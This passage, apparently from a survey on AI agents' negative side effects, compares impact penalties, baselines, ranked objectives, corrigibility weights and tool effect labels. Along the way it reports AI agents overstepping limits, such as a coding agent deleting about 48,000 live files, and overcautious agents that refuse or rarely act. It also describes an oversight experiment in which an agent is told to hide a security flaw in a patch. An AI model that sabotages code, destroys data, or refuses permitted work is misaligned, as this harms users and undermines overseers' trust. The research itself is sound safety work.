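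Suppose the user wanted the space to save a recording. The designer can add "user saves recording" to the plan, with *space free* as its precondition. This links the deletion to a consumer that comes after the agent's own work. Recovering the video threatens this link, because the paper is still on the disk and the recovery would use up the space. The recovery can't come before the deletion, so the agent has to put it off until the user has saved the recording.

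This suggests a clean-up rule under which the agent may undo a change once no later step needs it. The agent needs the door open only while it walks out, so it may close the door behind it. The vase's owner still needs the vase, so the agent may not put it back on the belt. The rule agrees with Lindner and colleagues' distinction between undoing a means to the task, which is usually desirable, and undoing a consequence of the task, which isn't. Under this rule, the designer has to name only the consumers that come after the plan, because the plan already contains the consumers of its means, such as walking through the door.

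A planner has to allow some breaks in links, or it would drive through the red light. Braking breaks a link because the car needs its speed to reach the destination. But the car can accelerate again after the light changes, and this second acceleration is a white knight because it restores the speed.

For tasks with a definite goal state, Lindner and colleagues propose a different way to decide which effects an agent may offset. Using a causal graph, the agent would leave alone everything that the goal state causes and could offset anything else. This doesn't require a list of consumers, but it protects every consequence of the goal, including unwelcome ones. If the free space allowed an unwanted program to install itself, the causal rule would protect the installation, whereas a rule based on consumers would protect it only if somebody had listed the program as a consumer. Applying the causal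 rule requires a reliable graph, while applying the consumer rule requires knowing who is entitled to the result.

### When protection should end

Naming a consumer protects the free space until the user saves the recording, but it doesn't protect the recording itself. If the agent had never acted, the disk would have stayed full and the recording wouldn't exist, so the recording counts as a difference from the baseline. An agent could delete it, which would bring the world closer to the baseline and leave *space free* true. Rewarding the agent for every step with free space would strengthen the incentive to delete it.

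The designer could add another link, from saving the recording to watching it, and then one for whatever the viewer does next. Lindner and colleagues point out that in all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. Nor can anyone list every consumer in such tasks. The plan also doesn't determine what counts as a consumer. A second user may want the space for a game, and a faulty program may fill it with an endless error log. Both need *space free*, and only someone who knows what the disk is for can say whether the agent should keep it free for them.

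Time matters even when everyone agrees on the consumers. Naiff and Goel think that undoing a temporary change soon afterwards is often desirable, but that reversing an old one can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it. If the agent recovers the video a minute after deleting it, the user has lost little. A month later, the user may have moved other work to the disk, relying on the freed space.

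They consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with doing nothing for $\tau$ steps. The agent can then clean up within this window but can't undo older changes. However, it can still offset the effects of its task within the window, and the comparison ignores effects that come later. The window works like a causal link that ends at a fixed time instead of at the step that needs the condition. For the door, a few minutes would be enough. For the recording, no fixed number of steps is right, because the user might watch it tomorrow or next year.

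### When doing nothing has consequences

The never-acted baseline depends on what everybody else would have done. Suppose a maintenance script deletes both files from the disk at midnight if it is still full. Without the agent, the paper would then be gone and the video would be one recovery step away. With the same auxiliary goals as before, the penalties after midnight are:

| Plan | Value of the paper goal | Value of the video goal | Difference from never acting |
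|---|---|---|---|
| Never acted | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A: delete paper | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: delete video | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Plan B gets the larger penalty because it saves the paper, which would otherwise have been lost. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be 0 for both plans. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint would still forbid plan A, because the constraint compares every later state with the start, when a copy of the paper existed.

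Schimpf and Fluri describe an extreme version of this problem for the future-task reward. Suppose that, unless the agent intervenes, somebody will build a second AI that destroys nearly everything. The reference agent in the imagined world does nothing, so it soon can't complete any future task. The real agent gets credit only for tasks that the reference agent could also complete, so its extra reward falls to zero whatever it does, even if it has prevented the disaster in the real world. From then on, the agent follows its original reward with no protection against side effects.

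Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver stops acting. If the agent takes over from a human while the car is already moving, the car crashes even in the never-acted baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that, under the stepwise baseline, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway in the crash caused by doing nothing. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

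In the comments on Vika's post, a reader asks whether a baseline should distinguish good default outcomes from bad ones. Vika replies that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen, and is only meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a designer who wants the car to arrive safely needs to compare the agent's actions with a baseline in which someone is driving.

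Chance makes the comparison harder still. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those occasions or break the vase on the others, so the researchers want to compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Outside a simulator, nobody knows how to replay the same chance events without the agent.

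Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, partly because any action in a chaotic environment can make the world very different from one particular imagined history. The agent would then incur a penalty only if it changed how likely an outcome was. However, an agent that always stopped the person and broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged, so it would incur no penalty for either the interference or the damage.

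Some newer proposals fix the default by agreement or leave it to a person. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of agents' actions, specifies the "do nothing" action in a contract. The operator can't change it after seeing the price, so they can't choose a default just to make the agent look harmless. The contract also lists the external things that matter, such as databases and legal commitments, and exempts changes that the agent can reverse quickly and cheaply. This exemption could cover deleting the video but not deleting the only copy of the paper.

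*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. In the disk example, this would mean comparing the agent with the user freeing the space by hand. The user would presumably delete the video or back up the paper first, so plan A would do worse than the baseline. Unlike inaction, this baseline gets the task done, but the agent has to predict what the user would do in order to calculate it.

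## When the task cannot be done without damage

So far in the disk example, the agent has been able to spare the paper by deleting the video or making a backup first. Now suppose the user needs free space within a minute, but for the next hour another program will be using the video and the backup tape will be busy. Only plan A, which deletes the paper, frees the space in time.

If the goal includes both *space free* and *paper on disk*, a causal-link planner reports that no plan exists, because no reordering or extra step removes the conflict. An agent with an impact penalty might delete the paper anyway, because the reward for freeing space can outweigh the penalty.

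### What a goal leaves open

Wellman and Doyle's account of goals explains why the goals themselves can't settle this conflict. Let $\gamma$ be a condition and $\beta$ a description of everything else about an outcome. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if, for every $\beta$ that allows the comparison,

$$(\gamma,\beta) \succsim (\neg\gamma,\beta),$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". With several goals, one outcome is sure to be at least as good as another only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals don't mention.

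Suppose the user's goals are free space and a surviving copy of the paper. Deleting the paper achieves the first, and doing nothing achieves the second. An outcome that achieved both would be at least as good as either, but it isn't available. The goals alone therefore don't determine which action to choose, and Wellman and Doyle conclude that a designer who wants a definite answer must also specify how strongly the agent prefers each competing goal.

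The designer also has to choose the right goals to compare. In one of their examples, a person wants to wear a raincoat when it rains but not otherwise, so wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, all else being equal, and the more basic goal is being dry. Similarly, a user who is happy to have the paper off the disk once there is a backup wants a copy to exist, but doesn't have *paper on disk* as a goal.

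### Refusing

Weld and Etzioni's planner would refuse to delete the paper. Zhang and colleagues' agent would first ask whether it may change the paper, and stop if the user said no. An agent that refuses does not have to estimate how bad the damage would be, and it makes no exception for any reward, however large.

But refusal doesn't help a user who wants the task done with as little damage as possible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that has puddles on every route to its destination. If the car refused to drive through any puddle, it would never arrive, even though its passengers might accept some splashing. It would also reject a route with one puddle just as it would reject a route with twenty.

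### Strict rankings

Under a strict ranking, also called a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares plans by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

The disk agent deletes the paper if it ranks the task first, and does nothing if it ranks avoiding damage first, however much the user needs the space. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms for such rankings and proved that they converge to policies that are optimal under the ranking. They also used the algorithms to impose safety constraints on an agent.

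A strict ranking of objectives works badly when options often differ slightly on the first objective. Suppose the agent could free space by emptying a cache, with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the paper. An agent that ranks avoiding damage first would leave the cache alone, because doing nothing carries no such risk. Almost every action on a real computer carries some tiny risk, so this agent would hardly ever act. An agent that ranks the task first would destroy the paper if that let it finish a second sooner.

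*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) concludes that strict rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. It suggests that keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, might be such an objective.

### Rankings with slack

A designer can soften a ranking by letting the agent give up a limited amount of its first objective to improve the second. This allowance is called slack. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, put the task first and the avoidance of side effects second. If $V^*$ is the best expected return on the task and $\delta$ is the slack, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the least expected damage among those satisfying

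$$V^* - V^{\pi} \le \delta.$$

They give three reasons for preferring this to a weighted penalty. The user cares more about the task, the two objectives may have different units (such as minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug), and weights are hard to tune. Slack is easier to state in ordinary terms. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller willing to arrive at most 20% later than by the fastest route.

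One of their test problems is a simulated car. Crossing a square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle causes damage of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose the car must cross 20 squares, three of which have puddles, and one of those puddles is near a pedestrian.

| Slack | Puddles the car crosses slowly | Driving cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
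| 0 | none | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | the one by the pedestrian | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | that one and one other | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | all three | 23 | 0 |

The agent can calculate how much slack it needs to avoid all damage. It solves the task normally, then removes every harmful action and solves it again. The difference in cost between the two solutions is the minimum slack, which here is 23 − 20 = 3. If no solution exists without the harmful actions, the algorithm returns infinity, as it would for the disk under its one-minute deadline. The user must then set the slack by hand.

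*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022) reports fuller tests by the same researchers, using the car and a robot that pushes a box across a floor with rugs. Each problem had five versions on a 15 × 15 grid. The agents had to learn which actions caused damage from feedback or exploration.

Where damage was avoidable, agents needed the least feedback when a person watched them and corrected their bad actions. Agents that asked about random actions also did much less damage after 500 questions, whether the person gave an exact penalty or rejected every harmful action. Agents that learned from demonstrations improved less reliably, because they got no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. As slack rose from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, damage tended to fall, and agents completed the task only slightly less efficiently.

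For box problems with unavoidable damage, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost, because the slack calculated for the other problems was usually within that limit. Most kinds of feedback still helped. Rejecting every harmful action worked less well than before, because the agent couldn't tell a mild stain from a severe one and so couldn't choose the lesser damage.

They also tested an agent with a weighted penalty. It did poorly with a learned estimate of the damage, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect one. The researchers had to adapt this method to their problems, so the comparison is only weak evidence against weights in general.

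One drawback of slack is that the agent will use as much of it as it needs for even a trivial reduction in damage, so a car with plenty of slack might take a long detour to avoid a single drop of water. The task also still comes first, so *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes the method as unsuitable for safety-critical damage.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that the best policy may also involve chance. Suppose freeing the disk space is worth 1 and the slack is 0.3. The disk agent can then do nothing with probability 0.3 and delete the paper with probability 0.7, which uses up the slack exactly. This lowers the expected damage, but few users would want chance to decide whether their only copy survives. An agent that isn't allowed to randomise has to delete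 the paper every time. Miura and colleagues add that the common shortcut of dividing the slack among individual states can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

### Putting a price on damage

A weighted penalty lets the agent do damage when the reward for the task exceeds the penalty. Suppose freeing the space in time is worth 1. Plan A has a relative reachability penalty of 0.75, as before. Without discounting, this measure doesn't count delays, so keeping the tape busy for an hour adds nothing to the penalty. Doing nothing scores 0.

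| Reward for the task | Penalty weight | Score of plan A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | delete the paper |
| 1 | 2 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | do nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | delete the paper |

With a reward of 1, the decision changes when the weight reaches 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The last row shows the main weakness of penalties. A weight of 2 protects the paper only against rewards of up to 1.5. If somebody later doubles the reward to make the agent work harder, the agent deletes the paper again, although nobody has decided that the paper matters less.

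Weighted penalties do handle trivial risks sensibly. At a weight of 2, a one-in-a-million chance of losing the paper lowers the agent's expected score by 0.0000015, so the agent empties the cache.

### Weights that enforce a ranking

Prices can imitate a strict ranking if the task reward has an upper limit and damage can't be arbitrarily small. Aran Nayebi uses this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, listed here from most to least important:

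1. waiting for a human's approval before acting;
2. keeping the off-switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by a form of attainable utility preservation;
5. doing the task.

Let $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ be the weights, $B$ the largest possible size of the task utility, and $c$ the size of the smallest non-zero impact. Nayebi requires

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5.$$

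If $B$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.75, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all three conditions. If $B$ rises to 2, the fourth weight would have to exceed 5.33, so with these weights the task could again outweigh the impact term. If $B$ stays at 1 but $c$ is 0.001, the fourth weight has to exceed 2,000.

The basic theorem concerns a one-round game in which the assistant can act at once and bypass the off-switch, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has zero impact, and only then pursues the task. The disk agent would therefore ask before deleting the paper.

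The proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that brings its impact to zero. This assumption causes a problem when the task requires damage. If deleting the paper counts as impact even after the user approves it, the impact is zero only if the user refuses. The assistant would then have a reason to choose true statements that discourage approval.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi gives an example in which the human approves everything and a fully corrigible assistant does harm. Similarly, a user who clicks "yes" without reading would lose the paper. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting has a worse expected result than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start isn't harmful on average.

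Another theorem allows for errors in what the assistant has learned and in its planning. In the one-round game, the probability of a safety failure is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines the two kinds of error and $C$ depends on the margin by which the weights meet the conditions. For the weights above, $C$ is about 5.3, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 5.3%.

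The guarantee is much harder to apply over many rounds, because a safe choice now might lead to lower rewards later. The weights can make up for this only if the discount factor is below both 1/2 and $c/(2+c)$, which is about 0.27 in the example, and an agent with such a low discount factor barely considers the future. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the size of the rewards, known as clipping. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.25, the formula for ten rounds contains a factor of about 350,000, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

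### Adjusting the price after each mistake

Another approach is to let the weight change with experience. Overman and Bayati do this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several evaluators give each possible action $a$ a score $q_i(s,a)$. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

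The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises after harm and falls after safe actions.

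Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ decisions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires finitely many states and actions, a harmless baseline, and a non-zero penalty for every other action. The agent must also observe each loss exactly, although weaker versions of the bound allow for noise and delay.

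Suppose the disk agent faces the one-minute deadline repeatedly, with a different irreplaceable paper each time. Let $U$ be 1 and $\Delta$ be 0.75 for deleting, and count each lost paper as a loss of 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\eta=0.3$ and a starting weight of 0, the agent deletes the first five papers, which raises the weight above 1.33, and then starts refusing. It refuses seven times, deletes another paper, and from then on deletes one in every twenty. It loses ten of the first hundred papers, which is within the bound of 10.4%.

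The method therefore controls how often harm occurs but does not guarantee that a particular paper will survive. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

The researchers tested it on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort. For half of the problems, on average, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The scores came from ten reviews by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, and the least thorough patch was the baseline.

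| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but it greatly reduced the number of problems the agent solved. With a 5% target, the agent's solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always chosen the least thorough patch.

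In a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, the violation rate was 10.9% with a 10% target, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Sometimes every choice involved a violation, so the researchers counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful choice. The least harmful choice therefore counts as zero violations, even when it does damage.

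### Removing the conflict

People can sometimes change the situation so that the agent no longer has to choose. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. In the box problem, someone could roll up the rug before the robot starts. The agent plans its task and shows the person examples of what it would do. The person estimates the damage and tries the change that would reduce it the most after subtracting the cost of the change. They undo the change if the agent can no longer do its task within the allowed slack, or if the damage doesn't fall.

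In the disk example, the user could plug in an external drive so that the agent could copy the paper and then delete the original within the minute. The agent wouldn't need a penalty weight to make this choice, but the user would still have to decide whether saving the paper was worth the cost of the drive.

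## Agents whose action effects are not written down

The user can decide whether the paper is worth the price of an external drive only if somebody knows that the deletion would destroy the last copy. In the disk example, this information comes from the action's delete list, which threat detection and Weld and Etzioni's violation function both use. An agent on a real computer has no such lists unless somebody writes them, and whoever writes them will probably leave something out.

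### When the classical assumptions fail

Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the starting state. Suppose the agent believes that the paper has a backup, but the backup file is empty. Under the dont-disturb constraint, the planner links *paper backed up* from the starting state to the deletion step and finds no step that threatens the link, so the agent deletes the only copy. Threat detection checks steps against links, so it can't reveal that the paper was never backed up. The agent would have to open the backup file to find that out.

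It also assumes that effects are certain. Suppose a backup fails without warning 2% of the time. Plan C still has its steps in the right order and no threats, but it loses the paper with probability 0.02. If the agent follows plan C for 100 different papers, the probability of losing at least one is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Reordering the steps can't reduce this risk, but the agent can reduce it by checking each backup before the deletion. If the check catches 95% of failures, the risk falls to 0.001 per paper and about 10% for all 100.

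Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether an action has taken effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites experiments by Li (2026) in which a request arrived twice or its first attempt was still in progress. Frontier agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of these cases, which does further harm if the action is a payment, though not if it is a deletion.

Another assumption is that nobody else changes anything. Suppose the user saves a new version of the paper after the backup and before the deletion. The agent then deletes the new version and keeps the old one. Saving the new version breaks the link between the backup and the deletion, but the planner couldn't treat it as a threat because it wasn't a step in the plan. The agent can guard against this by comparing the file with its backup just before deleting it. Researchers have long used such execution monitoring to check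 whether a plan still works. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggests monitoring possible side effects in the same way.

The last assumption is that each action's list of effects is complete. A missing effect is harder to guard against because the agent doesn't know what to check.

### Effects that follow from other effects

Many effects are missing from an action's description because they are indirect. Deleting a folder also deletes the files in it, and deleting a file breaks every document that loads it. These effects depend on how the disk is organised at the time, so the action can't have one fixed list of effects. The difficulty of representing indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

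One remedy is to write general rules about which facts can be true together and let the planner derive an action's remaining effects. For example, the rule "a file exists only if its folder exists" covers every file that disappears with its folder. On a disk with 200 folders and 10,000 files, listing a separate conditional effect for each pair of folder and file would take 2 million entries.

But the rule doesn't determine what happens when somebody tries to delete a folder that contains files. The Unix command "rm -r" deletes the files too, while "rmdir" deletes a folder only if it is empty, which is an extra precondition. The difficulty of listing every such precondition is called the qualification problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* lists both problems among the practical reasons why agents' models leave out relevant details.

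SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an example from September 2026. An agent repairing software for analysing stock-option data had to rebuild a test environment. Some of the folders were junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files, and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover the file history. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the developer reported that the agent was Claude Code and had written the faulty clean-up script itself.

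A rule against deleting live files might not have helped. If the planner's description of the clean-up included only test files, the violation function would have found no conflict with the rule. The script needed to check each folder's actual location before deleting anything in it.

### Why an agent can't rule out all interference

Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, argued that more rules and more reasoning can't solve the problem completely. A planner that makes a separate plan for each part of its goal must know, before it merges the plans, whether a step in one would destroy a fact that another still needs. To find out, it has to work out whether performing that step in those circumstances implies that the fact is false.

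A STRIPS planner checks for interference by looking up an action's effects in a list, which always takes a finite amount of time. A general agent has to infer the effects from everything it knows. Even if the agent uses only first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can always decide whether one statement follows from others. A program that searches through the consequences will eventually find any interference that exists. But if there is none, the program may run forever, so the agent can't treat the lack of a result as proof that the action is free of interference. Realistic reasoning is harder still because it is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn earlier conclusions.

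An agent that required certainty would therefore never carry out a plan. Pollock observes that people instead assume their plans don't interfere, look for evidence that they do, and go ahead if they haven't found any by the time they have to act. He built a planner that works this way. If it discovers interference, it withdraws the conclusion that the merged plan will work and tries to repair the plan.

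Suppose there is a 10% chance that deleting a file will damage something, and each minute of searching has a 50% chance of finding the damage if it exists. After three minutes of finding nothing, the probability of damage is about 1.4%. After ten minutes it is about 0.01%, but it never reaches zero.

Pollock's argument doesn't apply to the disk example because a finite table lists the effects of its actions. Weld and Etzioni's fast check also depends on such a table. A designer can keep the check fast by restricting what the agent's model can express, but the model may then leave out a side effect the agent should avoid.

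Assuming no interference is also riskier for side effects than for subgoals. If a step breaks a subgoal, the plan fails, and the agent has a chance to notice and try again. But a robot that breaks a vase can still deliver its box. It therefore makes sense for an agent to search longer before an action it can't undo.

### Action models learned from data

A program can also learn what actions do by observing them. This saves people from writing out the effects, but it makes incomplete goals more likely, because the person who writes the goal no longer writes the action model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* warns that people who use a learned model may not know which fluents it contains. They may also misunderstand a fluent, for example by misjudging how small an object has to be to count as *small*, or trust a model that wrongly rules out a side effect.

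People without training in planning may also expect the system to fill in common-sense requirements, especially if they can give it instructions in ordinary language. Language models are already good at turning such instructions into formal goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers. All six correctly translated more than 92% of the goals into PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. But a correct translation of "free some space" is {*space free*}, which plan A satisfies.

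Learned models also have an advantage, because a model built for general use may contain thousands of fluents, including many the user never considered, and the planner can at least predict changes to them. This works only if the learning method keeps facts that don't matter for the immediate task. If a program learns its own fluents from camera images and keeps only those that help it move boxes, it may discard the ones that describe the vase.

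Rare effects are easy to miss. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives the example of a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20% of those slips. If it slips on 5% of pushes, it scratches the wall on 1% of all pushes. A record of 100 pushes then has about a 37% chance of containing no scratches, and a model learned from such a record would probably leave the effect out.

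New surroundings can also reveal effects missing from earlier data. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The manufacturer could have tested the robot for years in homes where people sleep in beds and never discovered this problem.

### Agents without causal links

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no written model of their actions. A policy network takes in a description of the current state and outputs an action. A network that has learned to back up files before deleting them may do so reliably, but it doesn't contain a causal link that an engineer could read. The engineer can work out the links from a completed run if somebody knows what each action did. Those links explain that run, but the engineer can't use them to predict what the network would do on another disk.

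Another approach is to examine the network's internal activity. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) investigates whether language models trained to plan represent the truth of individual facts in a simple, readable form. If the disk agent had such a representation, an engineer could tell whether it registered that the paper was on the disk, but not whether it would try to keep the paper there.

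Agents based on language models are easier to inspect because they can write out their plans and use tools that have names and descriptions. A separate program could turn a written plan into steps and search them for threats. But the agent might not follow its written plan, so the program would also have to check each tool call.

### How well language models handle listed effects

Frontier language models have become good at classical planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with a program. It also tested versions of the problems in which random strings replaced all meaningful names. Classical planners don't use the meanings of names, so their scores stayed the same.

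| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The language models needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which can solve some of the problems within seconds on a single processor.

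In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This gives the best plan for the Sussman anomaly, which takes three moves. In larger problems the method can waste moves, but it avoids most of the interference between subgoals that caused problems for early planners.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) made this interference harder to avoid. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to build a tower from blocks buried in other towers. In the easier version, each starting tower contained at most one of the required blocks. In the harder version, each contained two, so the model had to decide where to put the upper block while it uncovered the lower one. It solved about 58% of the problems in both versions, but the share it solved in the fewest moves fell from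 21% to 10%. Its valid plans for the harder version were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. STRIPS similarly solved the anomaly in five steps instead of three.

Both studies tested older models, so the results probably understate what current models can do. But both studies gave the models a list of every action's effects. They show that language models can deal with interference when they know the effects, but they didn't test whether the models can foresee effects nobody has described.

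### Tools that declare their effects

Developers can already label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory. Trofimov and Novikov's (2026) census of 98,291 tools found that such labels are common but too coarse to describe what a call does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites this finding and tests more detailed declarations in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool belongs to one of four types.

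| Type | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Doesn't use the stored data | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Create an event | Read the relevant data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that can't be taken back | Send an email | Ask the user first |

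Each tool also has a declaration of which data it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has a different result from calling it once. If one call writes data that another reads, a program that optimises the agent's work must not reorder the two calls. This rule resembles a planner's threat test but is less precise, because the declaration identifies which data may change, but not which fact becomes false.

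In the disk example, a tool for deleting files would count as destructive whichever file it deleted. The agent would have to ask the user before plan B as well as plan A, even though it could recover the video. Weld and Etzioni's planner handles this better because its check depends on whether the file has a backup.

A program scores an agent by replaying the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office. The agent fails if it doesn't reach the goal, changes anything outside the goal, or breaks a safety rule. On 498 tasks of the kinds used in training, the small language model Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without permission and changed unrelated items in 10% of tasks. Training it on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% and eliminated the violations.

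The researchers then gave the models 547 shopping tasks with tools that none of them had seen in training.

| Version of the model | Shopping tasks completed | Destructive calls without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects written in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same, with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
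| Trained further to prefer correct actions to wrong ones | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less likely to ask before spending money. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before any action it couldn't undo. Adding the actions' effects to the descriptions helped only slightly, and the reduction in violations per task wasn't statistically significant. The safest version completed the fewest tasks.

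These are small models in a simulated world where all the declarations are correct. Larger models may generalise better, but they would still depend on someone writing the declarations correctly.

### Penalising harm to an absent team

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for harming people whose needs the agents don't know about. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns. The reviewer who normally handles such changes is unavailable, but the owner can make the change as a favour. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks a service run by an absent team, but a harmless alternative exists.

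The researchers ran 200 trap tasks per condition with the model GPT-6-Luna. Besides the penalty, they tried two kinds of feedback after a failure. One listed all recently edited files, and the other identified the change that caused the problem. The last two columns combine the reported rates.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
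|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
| Cause of the failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% | 69.0% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also reduced the total number. The agents asking for help completed 70.5% of their tasks, down from 77.5%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly because agents cooperated less.

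However, harmless favours became more common, so the agents didn't simply become less willing to help. The seven-point fall is also uncertain, because the same model's favour rate of 70.2% in the main experiment had a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 81%, even with more than twice as many runs.

Feedback reduced harm by about as much as the penalty did, without reducing help. It may work better because, like a threatened link, it gives the agent information for choosing a different change. But the feedback arrives only after something has broken, so it is safer to use on a copy of the system.

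### Comparing the state before and after

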